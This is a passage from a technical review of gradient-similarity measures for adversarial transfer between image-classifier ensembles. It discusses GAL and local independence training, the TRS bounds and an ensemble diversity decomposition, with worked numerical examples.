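Here zₖ is the raw score, or logit, for label k, pₖ is the confidence that the classifier computes from the logits, and yₖ is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the rest. If the network fits a training picture almost perfectly, the correct label may have a confidence of 0.9999. Every factor in brackets is then at most 0.0001 in size, so the gradient is tiny. Its direction depends on how the remaining 0.0001 is divided among the wrong labels. That division barely affects the loss, so training hardly controls it. Two networks that behave almost identically could therefore have gradients with a low cosine similarity on such a picture.

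Numerical safeguards can make this worse. Ross and colleagues add a small constant to the denominator of the cosine to avoid dividing by zero. If both gradients have length 10⁻⁵ and the constant is 10⁻⁸, a true cosine of 0.5 comes out as about 0.005, and the pair looks diverse only because both networks are confident. Held-out pictures reduce the problem, though a network can be very confident on those too.

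The gradient of the logits avoids the shrinking factor. Ross and colleagues work with two labels and differentiate the log-odds, the difference between the two logits, which can be computed without knowing the correct label. Here the cosine is the same as for the loss gradient, because the two gradients differ only by a positive scale factor and a sign, and the sign is the same for both classifiers. With ten labels, the loss gradient combines nine such differences, and the evaluator must decide which of them matter. Adam and Speciel instead use the gradient of the confidence in the correct label, which for a single picture points opposite to the loss gradient and so gives the same cosine.

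Evaluators must also choose where to take the gradient. Most use the clean image, but an attack computes nearly all of its gradients at other points. *The Scissors Effect* (2026) compares a network's gradient at a clean image with its gradient after tiny random noise is added. The cosine was 0.98 to 1.00 for robust classifiers, 0.85 for a standard ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and 0.64 for a standard ResNet-50 on ImageNet. A modest cosine between two standard networks may therefore partly reflect noise in each network's gradient. Averaging each gradient over several noisy copies of the image would reduce this noise.

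Robust classifiers seem much safer in this respect, but an attack moves further than tiny noise does. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) follows PGD and compares the gradients at successive steps. At the first step, the mean cosine was 0.758 for a network adversarially trained with a budget of 0.1, but 0.198 for one trained with a budget of 0.2. The second network's gradient had turned by almost 80 degrees, even though that network was by far the more robust, with 68.24% accuracy at a budget of 0.2, compared with 8.35% for the first. For such a classifier, the gradient at the clean picture describes little beyond the start of an attack. An evaluator could also compute cosines along the attack's path, but that would require running an attack, which the measure was supposed to make unnecessary.

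How to treat negative cosines depends on the purpose. Kariyappa and Qureshi regard −1 as ideal for two classifiers, because a perturbation that raises one classifier's loss then lowers the other's. *TRS* uses the absolute value, which is lowest when the gradients are at right angles, on the grounds that two networks with opposite gradients contradict each other instead of merely differing. Ross and colleagues square the cosine, with the same effect. Suppose a pair has a cosine of 0.5 on half of the pictures and −0.5 on the rest. The signed average is 0, the average absolute value is 0.5 and the average square is 0.25. None of these is satisfactory for an operator worried about transfer, because perturbations are likely to transfer on the half with positive cosines, whatever happens on the other half. A histogram of the cosines would show this split.

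With several classifiers, averaging over pictures before taking the maximum over pairs can also hide the worst case. Suppose there are three classifiers, A, B and C, and three pictures. The gradients of A and B have a cosine of 0.6 at the first picture, as do those of A and C at the second and B and C at the third. All other cosines are zero. Averaging over pictures first gives 0.2 for every pair, so the maximum is 0.2. Taking the maximum at each picture, as Kariyappa and Qureshi do, gives 0.6 every time. The higher figure better describes what an attacker faces, since an attacker works on one picture at a time.

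Averaging first makes more sense for choosing which classifiers to combine. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) begins with the pair whose average similarity is lowest, then repeatedly adds the candidate whose highest similarity to any classifier already chosen is lowest. Here the attacker wants variety, because a perturbation that fools several dissimilar surrogates is more likely to fool an unseen target.

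*TRS* defines gradient similarity by the highest and lowest cosine over all possible inputs and labels. The proofs use these values, but nobody can compute them for a real network. The largest cosine found in a sample of images is only a lower bound on the highest value.

All of these versions need usable gradients, which some defences do not have. JPEG compression is not differentiable, and a defence that adds random noise gives a different gradient on each run. Wang and colleagues also object that robust classifiers have gradients close to zero over much of the picture, so a cosine over all values counts many pixels to which the classifier hardly responds. They instead replace each gradient value with +1, −1 or 0, using 0 when its magnitude is below 10⁻⁵, and take the cosine of the resulting Adversarial Sensitivity Maps. For non-differentiable defences, they build the maps from how the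 output responds to random noise.

Reducing the gradient to signs suits an ℓ∞ attack, which also uses only the signs. But the fixed threshold brings back the dependence on gradient length that the cosine removed. If a classifier is very confident on a picture, its gradient there may have no values above 10⁻⁵, and Wang and colleagues then set its similarity to every other classifier to zero.

### What it costs, and training against it

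Gradient similarity takes very little computation to measure. Each classifier needs one forward and one backward pass per picture, and calculating the cosines takes almost no time. For the 69 networks and 5,000 pictures of Hwang and colleagues, that would be 345,000 gradients. Their 50-step PGD attack needed about 17 million, not counting the computation to test the perturbations on other networks.

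The other practical attraction is that the cosine is differentiable, whereas a count of successful attacks is not: it jumps when a label changes and is flat everywhere else. A trainer can therefore add the cosine, or GAL, to the training loss and let gradient descent push the classifiers apart. Kariyappa and Qureshi minimise

(1/N) Σᵢ Lᵢ(x, y) + λ · GAL

where N is the number of classifiers and λ sets how much the trainer cares about diversity relative to accuracy.

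Training with this penalty takes more computation than measuring gradient similarity. The penalty is computed from input gradients, so lowering it requires second derivatives, which describe how those gradients change with each parameter. The software has to differentiate through the backward pass and keep the intermediate results for all the classifiers in memory at once. Ross and colleagues report that training small networks took about 1.5 times as long with the penalty as without it.

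The choice of activation function also affects gradient similarity. Many networks use ReLU units, which pass positive values through unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. A unit at zero passes no gradient back. Kariyappa and Qureshi found that this left many zeros in the input gradients, and where a product in the cosine is zero, training gets no signal about how to change it. They switched to Leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative values instead of setting them to zero. Ross and colleagues used ordinary ReLU in their main experiments with some success, but got more consistent behaviour on artificial data from softplus, a smooth version of ReLU. The zeros matter less when similarity is only being measured, but two networks can still get a low cosine just because their nonzero gradient values fall in different places.

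The penalty acts only on the inputs where the trainer computes it. Kariyappa and Qureshi wanted low coherence at and around each training image, so they also trained on copies with random noise added. This samples the neighbourhood only sparsely, because random noise seldom points in the directions an attack would take.

### Local independence and the gradient diversity rating

Ross and colleagues developed their penalty for training ensembles, in a setting with no attacker. Networks that fit the same training data can still disagree on inputs unlike any they have seen, and an ensemble benefits when they do. Ross and colleagues call two classifiers locally independent at an input if the small step that most increases one's output leaves the other's unchanged. When each output is approximated as linear, this means the two gradients are orthogonal. Their method, local independence training,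 adds λ times the average squared cosine between the gradients of each pair of classifiers to the ordinary training loss. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) presents the same squared cosine as a way to make models diverse.

To test it, they trained ensembles on the half of each dataset nearest the origin and tested them on the farther half. They scored each ensemble by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. On radar measurements, the method raised AUC to 0.96, from 0.87 for networks retrained from random starts. It raised AUC from 0.92 to 0.96 on mushroom descriptions and made no difference on sonar data. In predicting deaths in intensive care, it raised AUC from 0.684 to 0.711 when trained on 1,000 patient visits, but made no difference with about a million.

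The same experiments suggest that the squared cosine can be a misleading measure of diversity when it is also the training target. Among ensembles trained by other methods, it was often close to the correlation between the members' mistakes on held-out data, which suggests that it is a decent measure for those ensembles. When sonar data were split at random, an ensemble whose members each learned from a random resample of the data scored about 0.5 on both. Local independence training brought the squared cosine down to 0, but the mistakes were still correlated at about 0.5.

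At most d classifiers can be independent in this way, because a space of d dimensions has only d mutually orthogonal directions. With 3,072 dimensions, this hardly constrains an ensemble of five. The data may impose a tighter limit, since every member must still classify it correctly. Ordinary data may also vary along only a few of the dimensions. If real inputs vary only in x₁, then x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ have orthogonal gradients but behave identically on every real input. Ross and colleagues suggest projecting the gradients onto the directions in which the data vary. This makes sense for their problem but would be a mistake when measuring shared vulnerability, because an attacker can change x₂.

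Adam and Speciel start from the attacker's side. For an ensemble and a picture x, they consider all the directions in which the picture could move and ask what share of them lowers every member's confidence in the correct label at once, according to the members' gradients. Averaging that share over a test set gives the gradient diversity rating, for which lower values are better. For two classifiers, with θ as the angle between their gradients,

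R(x) = (π − θ) / 2π, where θ = arccos( cos(g₁, g₂) )

R is the proportion of all directions that lower both classifiers' confidence. It is 0.5 when their gradients are identical, 0.25 when the gradients are orthogonal, and zero only when they are exactly opposite.

For three classifiers, the share also depends only on the pairwise angles. It equals ½ − S/(4π), where S is the sum of the angles in radians. The cosines of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 from the earlier example correspond to angles of about 84, 78 and 60 degrees, giving a share of 0.19. Three orthogonal gradients would give 0.125, and three identical ones 0.5. With five or more classifiers the exact calculation becomes impractical, and Adam and Speciel estimate the share by drawing random directions and counting those that lower every classifier's confidence.

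Adam and Speciel also criticise the pairwise cosine as a training target for larger ensembles. Three gradients can all be 120 degrees apart, with cosines of −0.5, but N gradients cannot all have pairwise cosines below −1/(N − 1), which is −0.25 for five gradients and about −0.05 for 20. The best achievable arrangement therefore approaches right angles as the ensemble grows. They argue that if separately trained networks already have orthogonal gradients, the penalty then adds almost nothing. However, Ross and colleagues found nearly parallel gradients, so that condition may not hold.

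Adam and Speciel acknowledge that the rating has limits. Three copies of one well-defended classifier score 0.5, the worst possible value, yet they may withstand attack better than three ordinary networks that score about 0.125. An ensemble with one member for each label, where each member always returns that label, scores zero, the best possible value, but is useless as a classifier. The rating also treats all directions as equally likely, while an attacker picks the most damaging one. In small tests on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, ensembles with lower ratings tended to be harder to fool, most clearly when the perturbation budget was small.

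### The diversity training experiments of 2019

Kariyappa and Qureshi's study is the clearest early attempt to turn the local linear argument into a defence. They trained ensembles of five networks with the GAL penalty (λ = 0.5) and compared them with ensembles trained without it. The attacker did not know the target's parameters, but used its architecture and training data to train a surrogate ensemble of five networks. Kariyappa and Qureshi then measured the target's accuracy on images altered to raise the surrogate's average loss.

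The table shows results on CIFAR-10 for ensembles of ResNet-20, a small convolutional network, under a ten-step momentum attack. Each step follows a running total of past gradients instead of only the latest one, which helps the perturbations transfer. The ℓ∞ budget is 0.03, close to the usual 8/255.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at ε = 0.03 | Accuracy at ε = 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
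| Ordinary | 88.9% | 10.2% | 6.3% |
| GAL penalty | 84.0% | 50.0% | 11.7% |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 87.9% | 66.5% | 30.5% |
| Both | 84.7% | 74.1% | 47.4% |

The rise from 10.2% to 50.0% is large for a method that never trains on adversarial examples. A shallower convolutional network improved from 9.0% to 35.0%, and an ensemble of mixed architectures improved from 10.6% to 42.4% while losing only 1.5 points of clean accuracy. At the larger budget, most of the protection against the momentum attack disappeared, as one would expect if the penalty controls the gradients only near the original image.

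Ensemble adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples made in advance against a separate fixed network, did better than the penalty alone and lost less clean accuracy. Adding the penalty to it gained another 7.6 points at the smaller budget and 16.9 at the larger one, so the penalty contributed something the adversarial examples had not. Some of the penalty's apparent effect may come from noisy copies of the training images, which Kariyappa and Qureshi describe only for the diverse ensembles. If the ordinary ensembles were trained without these copies, the two groups differed in both the penalty and the training data.

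All of these results are for black-box attacks from 2019 or earlier. *TRS* later found that ensembles trained with GAL retain little accuracy when the attacker has full access to them.

Kariyappa and Qureshi plotted histograms of coherence for each ensemble to check that the penalty had worked as intended. The ensembles trained with GAL had lower coherence than those trained without it, whether or not they also used adversarial examples. Ensemble adversarial training alone left coherence higher than the GAL penalty did, yet those ensembles were harder to fool by transfer, with 66.5% accuracy against 50.0%. Ranking these two defences by coherence therefore gives the wrong order, perhaps because coherence does not measure how strongly each network responds to a perturbation.

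Kariyappa and Qureshi's last experiment counted shared adversarial directions, which are mutually orthogonal perturbations that each fool the ensemble. The method, which earlier researchers devised for single networks, starts from the signs of the loss gradient and flips some of them in a fixed pattern. With four directions, each keeps three of every four signs, so all four mostly follow the gradient while remaining orthogonal to one another. The experiment tried sets of up to 64 directions at budgets of 0.03, 0.06 and 0.09 on the shallower CIFAR-10 ensemble. At every budget, the diverse ensemble was less likely than the ordinary one to have adversarial directions.

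This result is consistent with the idea that diversity training shrinks the region where one perturbation fools several networks. It also provides evidence that the cosine doesn't, because the evaluator tests each perturbation. However, this evidence is not fully independent, because the search builds every direction from the loss gradient, which the penalty has altered. Gradient masking would lower the count in the same way without any real gain in robustness.

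## Why gradient similarity captures only part of shared vulnerability

When two classifiers' gradients are at right angles, an attacker who can see only the first classifier will struggle to fool the second, but an attacker who can see both can step in a direction between the two gradients and raise both losses at once. Two classifiers can therefore share a weakness when the cosine between their gradients is zero, even if their losses are perfectly linear. Real losses also curve, and an ensemble's loss under attack depends on more than the angles between its members' gradients. These are the main reasons to think that gradient similarity measures only part of shared vulnerability.

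### A step between two gradients

Let g₁ and g₂ be gradients of the same length G with cosine c, and let u₁ and u₂ be the same vectors scaled to length 1. The attacker has an ℓ2 budget ε and wants both losses to rise, so the smaller of the two increases is what matters. If the losses are linear over the budget, a perturbation δ raises them by G(δ · u₁) and G(δ · u₂). The smaller of two numbers cannot exceed their average, so

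min(δ · u₁, δ · u₂) ≤ ½ δ · (u₁ + u₂) ≤ ½ ε ‖u₁ + u₂‖

The squared length of u₁ + u₂ is 1 + 1 + 2c, so the smaller increase is at most εG √((1 + c)/2). The attacker reaches this limit by spending the whole budget halfway between the two gradients, where both losses rise equally. A white-box attack on one classifier alone would raise its loss by εG. One perturbation can therefore achieve

√((1 + c)/2)

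of each classifier's worst local loss increase. *TRS* proves the upper limit as a lemma. If the gradients differ in length, the halfway step still gives each classifier this share of its own maximum.

| Cosine | Step along g₁: change in the second loss | Step halfway: increase in both losses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 87% |
| 0.25 | 25% | 79% |
| 0 | 0% | 71% |
| −0.5 | −50% | 50% |
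| −0.9 | −90% | 22% |
| −1 | −100% | 0% |

All figures are percentages of the white-box maximum. The middle column equals the cosine, so the cosine is a suitable measure for an attacker who has only a surrogate. The last column falls much more slowly and reaches zero only when the gradients are exactly opposite.

In the previous section's example, the gradient had length 4 and the budget was 0.5. A transferred attack at a cosine of 0.25 lowered the score for "cat" only from 0.9 to about 0.55. If both classifiers have these values, a step in the direction halfway between their gradients adds 1.58 to each loss and lowers both scores to about 0.19. Even at a cosine of zero, the halfway step lowers both scores to about 0.22, which is low enough for another label to overtake "cat" in both classifiers.

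By the same result, if an attacker needs a perturbation of length r to fool either classifier alone, fooling both at once takes a length of r √(2/(1 + c)), or 1.41r when the gradients are orthogonal. With the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5, orthogonal gradients therefore rule out a common perturbation only on pictures where fooling a single classifier takes a length of more than 0.35. This is one reason to expect few pictures where an attacker can fool either classifier but not both with the same perturbation, which are the pictures that make random selection worthwhile in Dbouk and Shanbhag's formula.

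Larger ensembles are harder to attack in this way, but counting the directions that lower every member's confidence overstates the difficulty. With m mutually orthogonal gradients of equal length, one step can achieve 1/√m of the maximum effect on each member, which is 45% for five members. Adam and Speciel's gradient diversity rating would be about 0.03 for those five, because only one direction in 32 lowers every member's confidence, but an attacker who can see the gradients can compute such a direction instead of searching at random.

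Under an ℓ∞ budget, the result depends on the individual gradient values as well as the angle between the gradients. Even a sign step built on one classifier can transfer to another when their gradients are at right angles, as in the previous section. With gradients g₁ = (3, 4) and g₂ = (4, −3), a sign step against the first classifier adds ε to both input values. This raises the second loss by 4ε − 3ε = ε, one seventh of its maximum increase of 7ε. An attacker who can see both gradients would instead add ε to the first value and ε/7 to the second, which raises each loss by 51% of its maximum increase.

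One perturbation can do the maximum local damage to two classifiers even when the cosine similarity of their loss gradients is zero. If the gradients are (1, 0) and (0, 1), adding ε to both values raises each loss by its full maximum under an ℓ∞ budget of ε. The same is true of any two classifiers that respond to entirely different pixels. An ℓ∞ budget limits each colour value separately, so changing one classifier's pixels doesn't reduce how far an attacker can change the other's. If the gradients instead have many independent, normally distributed values, one perturbation can raise each loss by about 71% of its maximum.

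Under an ℓ2 budget, the share is a fixed function of the cosine, so the cosine can be converted to the share, and a pair with a lower cosine has a smaller common increase. The cosine therefore ranks pairs correctly as long as their losses stay linear over the whole budget, but the losses of neural networks often don't.

### Why wiggly classifiers can be orthogonal and still fail together

A loss is β-smooth if, for every pair of inputs x and x′ and every label y,

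‖∇L(x, y) − ∇L(x′, y)‖ ≤ β ‖x − x′‖

If β = 0, the gradient never changes and the loss is linear. Otherwise, the gradient can change by up to βε within the budget, and the linear prediction of the loss can be wrong by up to ½βε². So a classifier with a large β can have almost any gradient at a picture without affecting its loss at the edge of the budget.

Consider an input of two numbers, s and t, and two classifiers with losses

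L₁ = 1 + t + z(s)  and  L₂ = 1 + t − z(s)

The function z is a fine zigzag whose slope alternates between +1 and −1 and whose value stays within 0.01 of zero. Each classifier makes a mistake when its loss exceeds 2. Where L₁ has gradient (1, 1), L₂ has gradient (−1, 1), and the two gradients swap on the next stretch of the zigzag. They are at right angles everywhere except at the corners, so their average cosine over any dataset is zero.

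The two classifiers are nevertheless almost the same. Both are wrong whenever t is above 1.01, and neither is wrong when t is below 0.99. Starting from a picture with t = 0, an attacker needs a perturbation of length at least 0.99 to fool either classifier, and slightly more than 1.01 is enough to fool both. The linear calculation instead gives about 0.71 for one classifier and about 1 for both. It therefore predicts a wide range of budgets in which an attacker can fool each classifier separately but not both with the same perturbation, when there is almost no such range.

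Rounding off the corners would make the losses differentiable, but the argument would still hold. The gradient would still change by a vector of length 2 over a distance of 0.02, so β would be at least 100. *TRS* illustrates the same possibility with a drawing of two decision boundaries that are arbitrarily close together but orthogonal almost everywhere. In its experiments, ensembles trained only for low gradient similarity had zero accuracy against PGD on CIFAR-10.

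### The TRS bounds

The theorems in *TRS* use gradient similarity and smoothness to bound how often an attack can transfer. They measure similarity with S̲ and S̄, the lowest and highest cosine between the two models' loss gradients over all possible inputs and labels. They assume that both losses are β-smooth and that the attack has an ℓ2 budget of ε. The paper covers targeted and untargeted attacks, and the bounds below are for untargeted ones.

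For the upper bound, no gradient may be longer than B. Then

Pr(transfer) ≤ (ξ₁ + ξ₂) / [ ℓ_min − εB(1 + √((1 + S̄)/2)) − βε² ]

The numerator adds the two classifiers' average losses on clean pictures, so the bound is smaller when both are accurate and confident. In the denominator, ℓ_min is the smallest loss that either classifier assigns to any wrong label on any clean picture, so it measures how strongly the classifiers reject wrong labels.

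The next term is the most that an attack can reduce this margin if the losses are linear. The attack can lower the loss of the wrong label by up to εB. It can also raise the loss of the correct label, but for at least one of the two classifiers this increase is at most εB √((1 + S̄)/2), because of the geometry of the halfway step. The last term, βε², accounts for curvature in the losses. The bound holds only when the denominator is positive.

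To compare the terms using invented values, suppose each classifier has an average clean loss of 0.05, and that ℓ_min = 4, B = 2 and ε = 0.5.

| β | Upper bound if S̄ = 1 | Upper bound if S̄ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7% | 4.9% |
| 7 | 40% | 18% |
| 10 | none | none |

At β = 10, the theorem gives no guarantee even if the highest cosine is zero. The zigzag classifiers have a β of at least 100, so with a budget of about 1, the curvature term alone would be at least 100. That is far more than any realistic ℓ_min, so the theorem gives no guarantee for classifiers whose gradients change this quickly, even if those gradients are orthogonal.

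The first row also shows that a low limit on transfer doesn't mean two classifiers fail differently. It compares two copies of one classifier, whose gradients have a cosine of 1 everywhere, and the theorem still limits transfer between them to 5.7%. The copies share every weakness, but they have few because the classifier is smooth, with short gradients and a wide margin. The limit can be this low because it applies to the raw transfer rate, not the normalised one.

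The lower bound applies to an attack that fools the surrogate with probability at least 1 − α:

Pr(transfer) ≥ (1 − α) − (η₁ + η₂) − [ε(1 + α) − c₁(1 − α)] / (ε − c₂) − [ε(1 − α) / (ε − c₂)] √(2 − 2S̲)

Here η₁ and η₂ are the two classifiers' error rates on clean pictures. They reduce the bound because a transfer counts only if both classifiers were right to begin with. To fool the surrogate, an attack must move the picture a distance of at least c₁ along the surrogate's gradient. Moving it a distance of c₂ along the target's gradient is always enough to fool the target. Curvature weakens the bound by lowering c₁ and raising c₂.

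The term √(2 − 2S̲) is the distance between the two gradients after each is scaled to length 1. A perturbation that moves a picture some distance along the surrogate's gradient moves it along the target's gradient by at least that distance minus ε √(2 − 2S̲). The subtracted amount is zero if the gradients point in the same direction everywhere, but at right angles it is about 1.41ε, which is more than the whole perturbation budget ε.

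Suppose the attack always fools the surrogate and neither classifier makes mistakes on clean pictures. The bound is then positive only if

c₁ − c₂ > ε √(2 − 2S̲)

Since c₁ cannot exceed the budget, and c₂ is above zero for any target that takes some effort to fool, the theorem can guarantee transfer only if the cosine exceeds 0.5 at every input. Separately trained convolutional networks often have an average cosine near zero, so the theorem does not guarantee any transfer between them. Attacks may still transfer often, because the theorem gives only a lower bound on the transfer rate.

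Greater smoothness lowers the upper bound on the transfer rate and raises the lower one. This narrows the range of transfer rates that a given similarity allows, which makes the cosine more informative but doesn't always make transfer rarer. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023) found in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* that adversarial training makes networks smoother as the training budget grows, so the smoothness objection is weaker for robust classifiers than for ordinary ones. It still applies, because evaluators usually attack robust classifiers with larger budgets, and the allowance for curvature grows with the square of the attack budget. The network in *Geometry Is Not Robustness* whose gradient turned by almost 80 degrees in one attack step was also robust.

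*TRS* also contains a theorem for two-label classifiers that does not involve gradients. It applies when both classifiers have error rates of at most e and the attack's altered pictures are distributed almost like natural ones, so that the probability of any event differs by at most ρ. If the attack fails against the first classifier with probability at most α, it fails against the second with probability at most α + 2e + ρ. For such an attack, the classifiers' accuracy alone would be enough to make them share vulnerability.

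The theorem's upper bound on the failure probability is uninformative for attacks that preserve a picture's true label, as adversarial examples are supposed to. An accurate classifier misclassifies at most a fraction e + ρ of such pictures, so the attack can succeed with probability 1 − α only if e + ρ is at least 1 − α. The bound then exceeds 1, and it would be informative only for attacks that change what the picture shows.

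### Extremes in the theorems, averages in practice

Evaluators average the cosine over a test set, usually at the correct label only, but the theorems require its lowest and highest values, S̲ and S̄. If two classifiers have a cosine of 0.9 on five pictures in 100 and zero on the rest, their average is 0.045 but S̄ is at least 0.9. S̄ also covers inputs that no one would submit, such as random noise. If the gradients point in the same direction at even one such input, S̄ is 1 and the upper bound is no better than for two copies of the same classifier.

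The other constants have the same problem. With ten labels, the highest predicted probability is at least 0.1, so any image that a classifier gets wrong has a wrong label with a loss of at most 2.3. A confident mistake brings ℓ_min close to zero and makes the denominator negative. Even the leading robust network for CIFAR-10 misclassifies about 6% of clean test images, so the theorem probably gives no bound for real pairs. It is useful for showing which quantities matter and in which direction, but it doesn't give a transfer rate for two particular networks.

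Zhang and colleagues narrow the gap by restricting both quantities to the data. They take the lowest cosine over the data distribution instead of over all inputs, and they replace the global β with the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. This eigenvalue measures the sharpest curvature at a given picture. Its largest value on the data is never greater than β, so a bound that uses it can be tighter. A strict proof also requires the curvature along the path from each clean picture to its altered version, where it may be higher.

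Zhang and colleagues measure both the curvature and the cosine as averages over sampled pictures. Although an evaluator can compute and compare these averages, the guarantee no longer applies to them. A low average is evidence about typical pictures, but an attacker can target the others.

Positive and negative cosines can also cancel in the average, which hides how the common increase varies between pictures. If two classifiers' gradients are at right angles on every picture, the average cosine is zero, and one perturbation can achieve 71% of both maximum increases on each picture. If the gradients are identical on half the pictures and opposite on the rest, the average cosine is also zero, but that share is 100% on the first half and zero on the second.

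### What else determines an ensemble's loss

Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *On the Diversity of Adversarial Ensemble Learning*, approach the problem from the ensemble's side. They ask how much lower its loss under attack is than the average of its members' losses, and what accounts for the difference. Without an attack, this has a simple answer for the squared loss. Let f̄ be the average of m members' outputs fⱼ. Then

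(f̄ − y)² = average of (fⱼ − y)² − average of (fⱼ − f̄)²

The last term is the ensemble's diversity, and anyone can compute it from the outputs. Under attack, the natural equivalent for two networks is

½ [ max (f₁(x + δ) − y)² + max (f₂(x + δ) − y)² ] − max (f̄(x + δ) − y)²

where each maximum is over all permitted perturbations. The attacker may use a different perturbation against each member, but needs a single one against the ensemble.

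Guo and colleagues prove that computing this quantity exactly is NP-hard for two networks with ReLU units. An algorithm that always computed it efficiently could also be used to efficiently solve many problems for which no efficient algorithm is known. The proof uses 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether the variables in a formula can be set to true or false so that every clause is satisfied. Each clause joins up to three variables, or their negations, with "or".

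In the construction, each input value stands for one variable in the formula, which the attacker sets to true by pushing the value up and to false by pushing it down. ReLU units can compute maximums and minimums, which serve as "or" and "and". The resulting network g reaches its highest output only if the formula has a solution. Guo and colleagues then add an input x₀ and build two networks. f₁ returns the smaller of g and x₀, and f₂ returns the smaller of g and −x₀. The attacker must push x₀ up to raise f₁ and down to raise f₂, so their average never rises above zero. The diversity is largest exactly when the formula has a solution.

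This pair resembles the two classifiers on the number line, where an attacker could fool either one but not both with the same move. However, the result only concerns exact values for specially built networks, and trained networks may be easier. The first step of the proof is that finding the worst perturbation for a single ReLU network is already NP-hard, so the same difficulty applies to counting successful attacks exactly. Both those counts and diversity therefore have to be estimated.

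Guo and colleagues make it computable by treating each member's output as linear in the perturbation. The worst loss of a member is then (|fⱼ − y| + ε‖∇fⱼ‖)², where ‖·‖ is the Euclidean length for an ℓ2 budget and the sum of absolute values for an ℓ∞ budget. Subtracting the ensemble's worst loss from the members' average gives

ensemble loss = average individual loss − prediction diversity − gradient diversity − cross diversity

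The three kinds of diversity are

prediction diversity = average of (fⱼ − f̄)²

gradient diversity = ε² [ average of ‖∇fⱼ‖² − ‖∇f̄‖² ]

cross diversity = 2ε [ average of ‖∇fⱼ‖ |fⱼ − y| − ‖∇f̄‖ |f̄ − y| ]

Prediction diversity is the ordinary kind, measured from the members' outputs on the clean input. Gradient diversity is large when the members' gradients are long but cancel out in the average. Cross diversity combines gradient lengths with errors on the clean input, and the cosine similarity between gradients contains no information about those errors. The cross-entropy loss, which most classifiers use, has a similar decomposition, in which cross diversity depends on how far the members' confidence scores under attack differ from the ensemble's.

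### Two pairs with the same cosine

A small example from Guo and colleagues shows that the cosine and the average individual loss together do not determine the ensemble's loss. The input is x = (1, 0), the correct output is y = 1, and the attacker has an ℓ2 budget of 2. The first pair is

f₁ = x₁ + x₂  and  f₂ = x₁ − 3x₂

Both models return 1 on the clean input, so neither has any error there. Their gradients have lengths √2 and √10, so their worst losses are (2√2)² = 8 and (2√10)² = 40, which average 24. Averaging the two models gives x₁ − x₂, whose gradient has length √2 and whose worst loss is 8.

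The second pair, with rounded coefficients, is

f₃ = 1.228x₁ + 1.987x₂  and  f₄ = 1.228x₁ − 1.987x₂

Both models return 1.228, an error of 0.228, and both gradients have length 2.336. Each model therefore has a worst-case loss of (0.228 + 2 × 2.336)² = 24. The average of the two models is 1.228x₁, which has a worst-case loss of (0.228 + 2 × 1.228)² = 7.2.

| | f₁ and f₂ | f₃ and f₄ |
|---|---|---|
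| Cosine between gradients | −0.447 | −0.447 |
| Average individual loss | 24 | 24 |
| Prediction diversity | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient diversity | 16 | 15.8 |
| Cross diversity | 0 | 1.0 |
| Ensemble loss | 8 | 7.2 |

The functions are linear, so the decomposition is exact here and curvature plays no part. The gap between 8 and 7.2 is only a tenth, but the example was built to prove that a gap can exist, and other pairs differ more. For two members with no clean error and gradients of lengths a and b, the ensemble's loss under an ℓ2 budget is a fraction

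½ [ 1 + 2abc / (a² + b²) ]

of the average individual loss. With a cosine of −0.447 and an average loss of 24, the ensemble's loss is 6.6 if the gradients are equally long, and approaches 12 if one is much longer than the other. An evaluator who reports only the cosine cannot tell these cases apart.

The example also shows that an ensemble's loss does not measure shared failure. The worst perturbation for the first ensemble, (1.41, −1.41), leaves f₁ at the correct value of 1 and moves f₂ to 6.66, so all the error comes from f₂. The worst perturbation for the second ensemble, (2, 0), moves both members to 3.68. The second ensemble has the lower loss, but its members fail together. Guo and colleagues decompose the risk of averaging the outputs, which can be high even when no perturbation fools every member.

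Guo and colleagues also tested the cosine similarity between gradients on small convolutional networks, which they trained independently on two CIFAR-10 classes and combined into ensembles of up to twelve. They used PGD budgets of 8/255 under ℓ∞ and 128/255 under ℓ2. As they added members, the ensemble's loss under attack kept falling, while the average cosine and the average individual loss barely changed. Gradient and cross diversity were generally larger than prediction diversity. They conclude that the average cosine is not enough to characterise an ensemble's diversity.

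The plots are weaker evidence for this than the worked example, because the number of members changes along each curve. By the same linear calculation, if m members have equally long gradients, no clean error and the same cosine c between every pair, the ensemble's loss is (1 + (m − 1)c)/m times the average individual loss. At a constant cosine of 0.5, this ratio falls from 0.75 for two members to 0.54 for twelve. So the cosine and the number of members could together predict a decline like the one in the plots. A more demanding test would compare ensembles with the same size and average cosine but different losses under attack.

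The cosine is still part of the decomposition. For an ℓ2 budget, Guo and colleagues write gradient diversity in terms of the gradients' lengths and pairwise cosines, and lowering the cosines while holding the lengths fixed always increases gradient diversity. In their example, gradient diversity accounts for all of the reduction in loss for the first pair and 15.8 of the 16.8 points for the second. This suggests that reporting gradient lengths and clean errors alongside the cosine would recover most of what the cosine misses, as long as the outputs are close to linear.

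But the zigzag classifiers violate that condition. The decomposition contains no β, and Guo and colleagues explain that curvature is difficult to add because, with second derivatives, the worst perturbation depends on the roots of high-order polynomials and has no simple formula. In the decomposition, prediction diversity doesn't change with the budget ε, cross diversity grows in proportion to it, and gradient diversity grows with its square. Gradient diversity therefore matters most at large budgets, where the linear approximation is least reliable.

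## Whether similarity scores predict transfer between classifiers

In theory, two classifiers can have a low gradient cosine and still share many adversarial examples. To find out how often this happens in practice, a researcher needs a similarity score and a transfer rate for each of many pairs of classifiers that were not trained to be diverse.

A similarity score could rank pairs of classifiers by how much attacks transfer between them, which would help an operator choose the best backup from several candidates. It could also predict the amount of transfer, which would let the operator estimate how much protection that backup gives. The published results seem to contradict one another partly because a score can rank pairs well but predict the amount of transfer badly.

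### Early evidence in favour

In 2018, Demontis and colleagues tested whether the cosine predicts transfer between classifiers that were small for the time. The classifiers told handwritten eights from nines in 784-pixel images. There was a simple and a complex version of each of five kinds: three linear methods, a support vector machine with a curved boundary, and a neural network with two layers of 50 units. They trained the surrogates and targets on separate sets of 5,900 digits and tested all 100 surrogate–target pairs. The attack followed the surrogate's gradient with a limit on the perturbation's ℓ2 norm, and the results are averages over ten random splits of the data.

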